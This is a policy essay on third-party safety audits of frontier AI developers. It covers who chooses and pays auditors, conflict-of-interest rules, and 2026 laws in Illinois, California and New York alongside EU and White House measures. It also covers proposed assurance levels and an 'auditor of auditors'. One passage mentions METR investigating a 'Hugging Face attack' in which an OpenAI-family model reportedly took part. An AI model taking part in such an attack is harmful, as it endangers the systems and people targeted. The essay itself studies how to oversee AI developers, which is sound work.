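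The small number of developers also makes it easier to re-check every audit. If six developers needed an audit each year, checking 20% would mean about one re-check a year. Re-checking all six would be better, and the cost would be small for companies of this size. But each re-check would need more qualified people and let more outsiders see secrets that could be dangerous in the wrong hands. The re-checkers could reduce the risk to secrets by working on the developer's premises and taking no copies away.

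Finally, somebody would have to act on the results. Gujarat's regulator could shut a factory down, but only the dirtiest plants seem to have responded. If a developer can ignore a bad audit result with few consequences, making the audit more accurate may not make its models much safer.

### What AI laws require

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies the requirement to companies that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The yearly audits begin in 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

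The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it, but the fee can't depend on the result. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must disclose who worked on the audit, any conflicts of interest they have and its procedures for managing them. The Act therefore treats organisations more strictly than individuals. An audit firm that owned shares in OpenAI couldn't audit it, but if the lead auditor's husband owned the shares, the Act would require only disclosure.

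The Act doesn't define "financial interest" or set a minimum amount. It isn't clear whether the term would cover Accenture's joint business with Anthropic, since helping other companies use Claude isn't the same as owning part of Anthropic. The Act also has no rotation rule, no cooling-off period and no general ban on consulting for the developer. An auditor could finish its report on a developer and start a lucrative consulting project for the same company days later.

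Another weakness is that developers partly set the standard they are audited against. The audit covers the part of the Act that requires each developer to write, publish and follow its own safety framework. The framework must address ten topics, including how the developer sets danger thresholds and protects its models from theft, but the developer decides how strict its commitments are. A company with modest promises could therefore get a better audit result than a more careful company that broke one of its stricter promises.

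Auditors can see all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes under the Act. The developer must publish the report within 30 days, but can remove trade secrets and information that might endanger security if it describes and justifies the redactions. State officials also get the redacted version, and DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the full report. But the Act exempts any full reports that officials hold from freedom of information requests, so its drafters apparently expected that some developers might share them.

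This makes an Illinois audit hard to re-check, because an official who suspected an auditor had been too lenient would need the evidence that the developer is allowed to remove. A simple amendment could give officials, or an outside team working for them, the right to read full reports at the developer's offices.

NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, argued in its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) that the audit requirement was impossible to meet because there were "no recognized auditing standards, certified auditors or established methodologies" for frontier safety audits. It also objected to penalties of up to $3 million.

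NetChoice has an interest in lighter rules, but much of this is right. The Act tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", and there are no agreed standards for frontier AI yet. If developers need audits before there are competent auditors, they may end up buying the AI equivalent of Gujarat's cheap certificates. Still, the Act left about 18 months between its signing and the first deadline, and a legal requirement gives people a reason to write standards. The penalty doesn't look crippling either, since $3 million is 0.6% of the revenue of the smallest company the audit rule covers and a tiny fraction of Anthropic's.

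California took a different approach with two bills that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. CIO Dive describes them as a framework for outside evaluation, and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) and *SB 813* (2026) record that both became law that day. AB 1405 sets up a public register of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813 creates a role for "independent verification organisations", which must stay independent of the companies whose AI models they assess.

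Senator Jerry McNerney's office calls SB 813, which he wrote, a voluntary framework. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has until the start of 2028 to certify the first organisations. A developer can seek a credible endorsement from a certified organisation, but may not ask for one if it expects a bad result. Certification could still help customers and insurers tell a serious evaluator from a poor one.

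AB 1405's independence standards also may not cover the voluntary evaluations that Anthropic and OpenAI arrange today. A 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes AB 1405 as covering audits that a state law requires, and SB 53, California's main frontier AI law, requires none. The committee's analysis of an earlier version of SB 813 describes a more ambitious plan. A new commission would write auditing standards, and the committee expected it to develop procedures for suspending or removing auditors.

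New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and doesn't require audits either. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that New York and California require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. A developer could describe a very limited arrangement and still comply.

Developers that sign the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models before release. The two main exceptions are when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, and when the developer searches early but can't find a qualified evaluator. Developers must explain their choice of evaluator, or the lack of one, to the EU's AI Office. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, but Meta refused. The second exception is sensible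 while evaluators are scarce, but a developer might fail to find a qualified evaluator because it offered very little time or money.

An older EU law, the Digital Services Act, sets stricter rules for auditors of technology companies. It requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms and search engines. The platform picks and pays its auditor, but the auditor can't have sold it other services related to the audit in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to sell it any in the 12 months after. The auditor also can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result.

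The main federal arrangement involving outside auditors is a White House accord with no legal force. The Associated Press reported that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the accord on 29 September 2026, and that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Donald Trump called it "morally binding", but a dissatisfied auditor could not enforce it.

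The FRONTIER Act, still a proposal, would do more about consequences. It would let the regulator order an emergency shutdown, a power closer to those of the Gujarat regulator than to anything in the accord. A good law would also need to give auditors enough access, because a regulator can't act on problems that auditors never see. DLA Piper notes that lawmakers are also considering independent audits in the "Great American AI Act", a bipartisan discussion draft.

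| Rule | Who chooses and who pays | What must be disclosed | What is forbidden | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer chooses and may pay | Audit staff's conflicts, the methods and a redacted report | Financial interests between auditor and developer; fees that depend on results | Signed in July; audits start in 2028 |
| California AB 1405 and SB 813 | Developers can seek a certified verifier but don't have to | Auditors join a state register with transparency standards | Verifiers that aren't independent of the companies they assess | Signed in September; SB 813 takes effect in January 2027 |
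| New York RAISE Act | Developer decides whether to use an outside assessor | How it uses third parties | No audit requirement | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU code of practice | Developer chooses | Reasons for choosing an evaluator, or for having none | Evaluators who aren't independent of the developer | Voluntary; published in 2025 |
| White House accord | No legal rule | No legal rule | No legal rule | Signed in September; voluntary |

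Illinois has the strongest audit requirement in the table, but it still lets developers choose and pay their auditors, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the law's detailed rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and publication. These rules should make a bad audit easier to notice, but they don't stop a developer from replacing a strict auditor the following year.

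### Who else could pay?

The pooled funding that Anthropic says it favours in the long term could work like the PCAOB's fee. The law would require every large developer to contribute, perhaps in proportion to its revenue, and an independent board would assign auditors and pay them from the pool.

The fee would have to be compulsory. Suppose five developers each give $20 million a year to a voluntary pool, and an auditor publishes a damaging report about one of them. That developer can't cut the auditor's fee directly, but it can threaten to withdraw its fifth of the pool. That threat would give every auditor paid from the pool a reason to prefer milder reports.

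Pooled payment would solve only part of the problem for evaluators who need a developer's technology. METR used about $400,000 of credits for OpenAI's models to investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the senator's website. OpenAI provided the credits free, and the model METR used came from the same family as one that took part in the attack. A pool could have paid OpenAI for the credits, but METR would still have needed OpenAI to supply the records, and perhaps a model good enough to analyse them.

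Whoever controls the pool could also become a new source of pressure. If developers had seats on its board, they might choose auditors none of them feared. If a government appointed the board, it might favour companies it liked, or go easy on all of them to help its industry compete with China's. A board with a mix of members, fixed terms and published reasons for each assignment would help, though experts with no ties to developers or the government are hard to find.

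Direct government funding has similar risks, and politicians can cut it. Its one clear advantage is that a government institute can have legal powers to demand information. Without such powers, it would still depend on developers' cooperation.

Insurers could also fund audits. An insurer that would have to pay for damage caused by an AI system has a good reason to want an accurate audit. But its losses stop at the policy limit, so it has less reason to care how far the damage from a disaster would exceed that limit. Insurance therefore seems better suited to ordinary failures than to catastrophes.

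The main constraint may be a shortage of qualified people rather than money. If five developers each spent what Anthropic has pledged for its work with Accenture, an average of $200 million a year, the total would be $1 billion a year. Developers pay very well and can offer shares, which an independent evaluator can't match without creating the conflict it is trying to avoid.

Strict independence rules also shrink an already small pool of experts who can do audits. Suppose an evaluator has 20 researchers, eight of whom left a developer in the past two years, two from each of four companies. Barring recent leavers from all audits would exclude all eight, while barring them only from audits of their former employer would exclude two from an audit of any of those companies. The narrower rule keeps most of the benefit, although someone hoping to return to the industry might still avoid annoying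 any potential employer.

A ban on other business has a similar drawback. Large consulting and accounting firms could hire hundreds of people for this work, but many of these firms sell services based on the models they would audit. Banning them would leave more of the work to small nonprofits. I still think the ban is worth having for public safety audits, because a regulator can't easily tell whether a sales partnership has softened a report. A large firm that wants the work badly enough can give up its partnership.

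### Grading the audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the developer tells them and mostly examine a particular system. At higher levels, they check more for themselves and look at the whole company, including its security, decision-making and internal use of models. At the highest level, they should be able to rule out significant deception by the developer.

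Brundage and colleagues consider level 1 the best of current practice and recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI. They want the leading companies to reach level 2 soon, which would require more access to private information and less reliance on the companies' own statements. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet technically or organisationally possible.

Such a scale would be useful because "independently audited" can currently describe audits of widely varying depth. METR's ten-day evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 and the work of its embedded team at Anthropic involved very different access, but a busy official might treat them as equivalent. Brundage and colleagues also want findings to expire when the facts behind them change, so that a developer can't keep advertising an audit of a model it has since altered.

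Developers may treat the lowest grade as a seal of approval. A customer who sees "AI Assurance Level 1" on a website might not realise that the auditor accepted much of the company's information without checking it. A plain description, such as "based mainly on information from the company", would be harder to misread.

The levels also do not measure an auditor's independence. An auditor could have excellent access, find no sign of deception and still depend on the developer for half of its income. To address this, Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of auditors' financial relationships, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and cooling-off periods for people moving between auditors and developers in either direction. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. A grade should probably come with a line stating who chose the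 auditor and who paid.

They would also create an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. The government would approve its standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This is probably the most important part of their plan, and the closest to Gujarat's re-checks. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that already evaluate AI or sell assurance, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. They may therefore gain from a rule that requires more audits, but would be less likely to gain from a body that could publicly overrule them.

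Such a body would have to recruit from the same small group of experts as the auditors and the developers. It could start with checks that don't require rare expertise. An experienced inspector from another industry could confirm that an auditor interviewed the people it listed, received the records it asked for and stated every limit on its access. Specialists would have to judge whether the auditor drew the right conclusion about a model, and the body could borrow a few from organisations that had no part in the audit.
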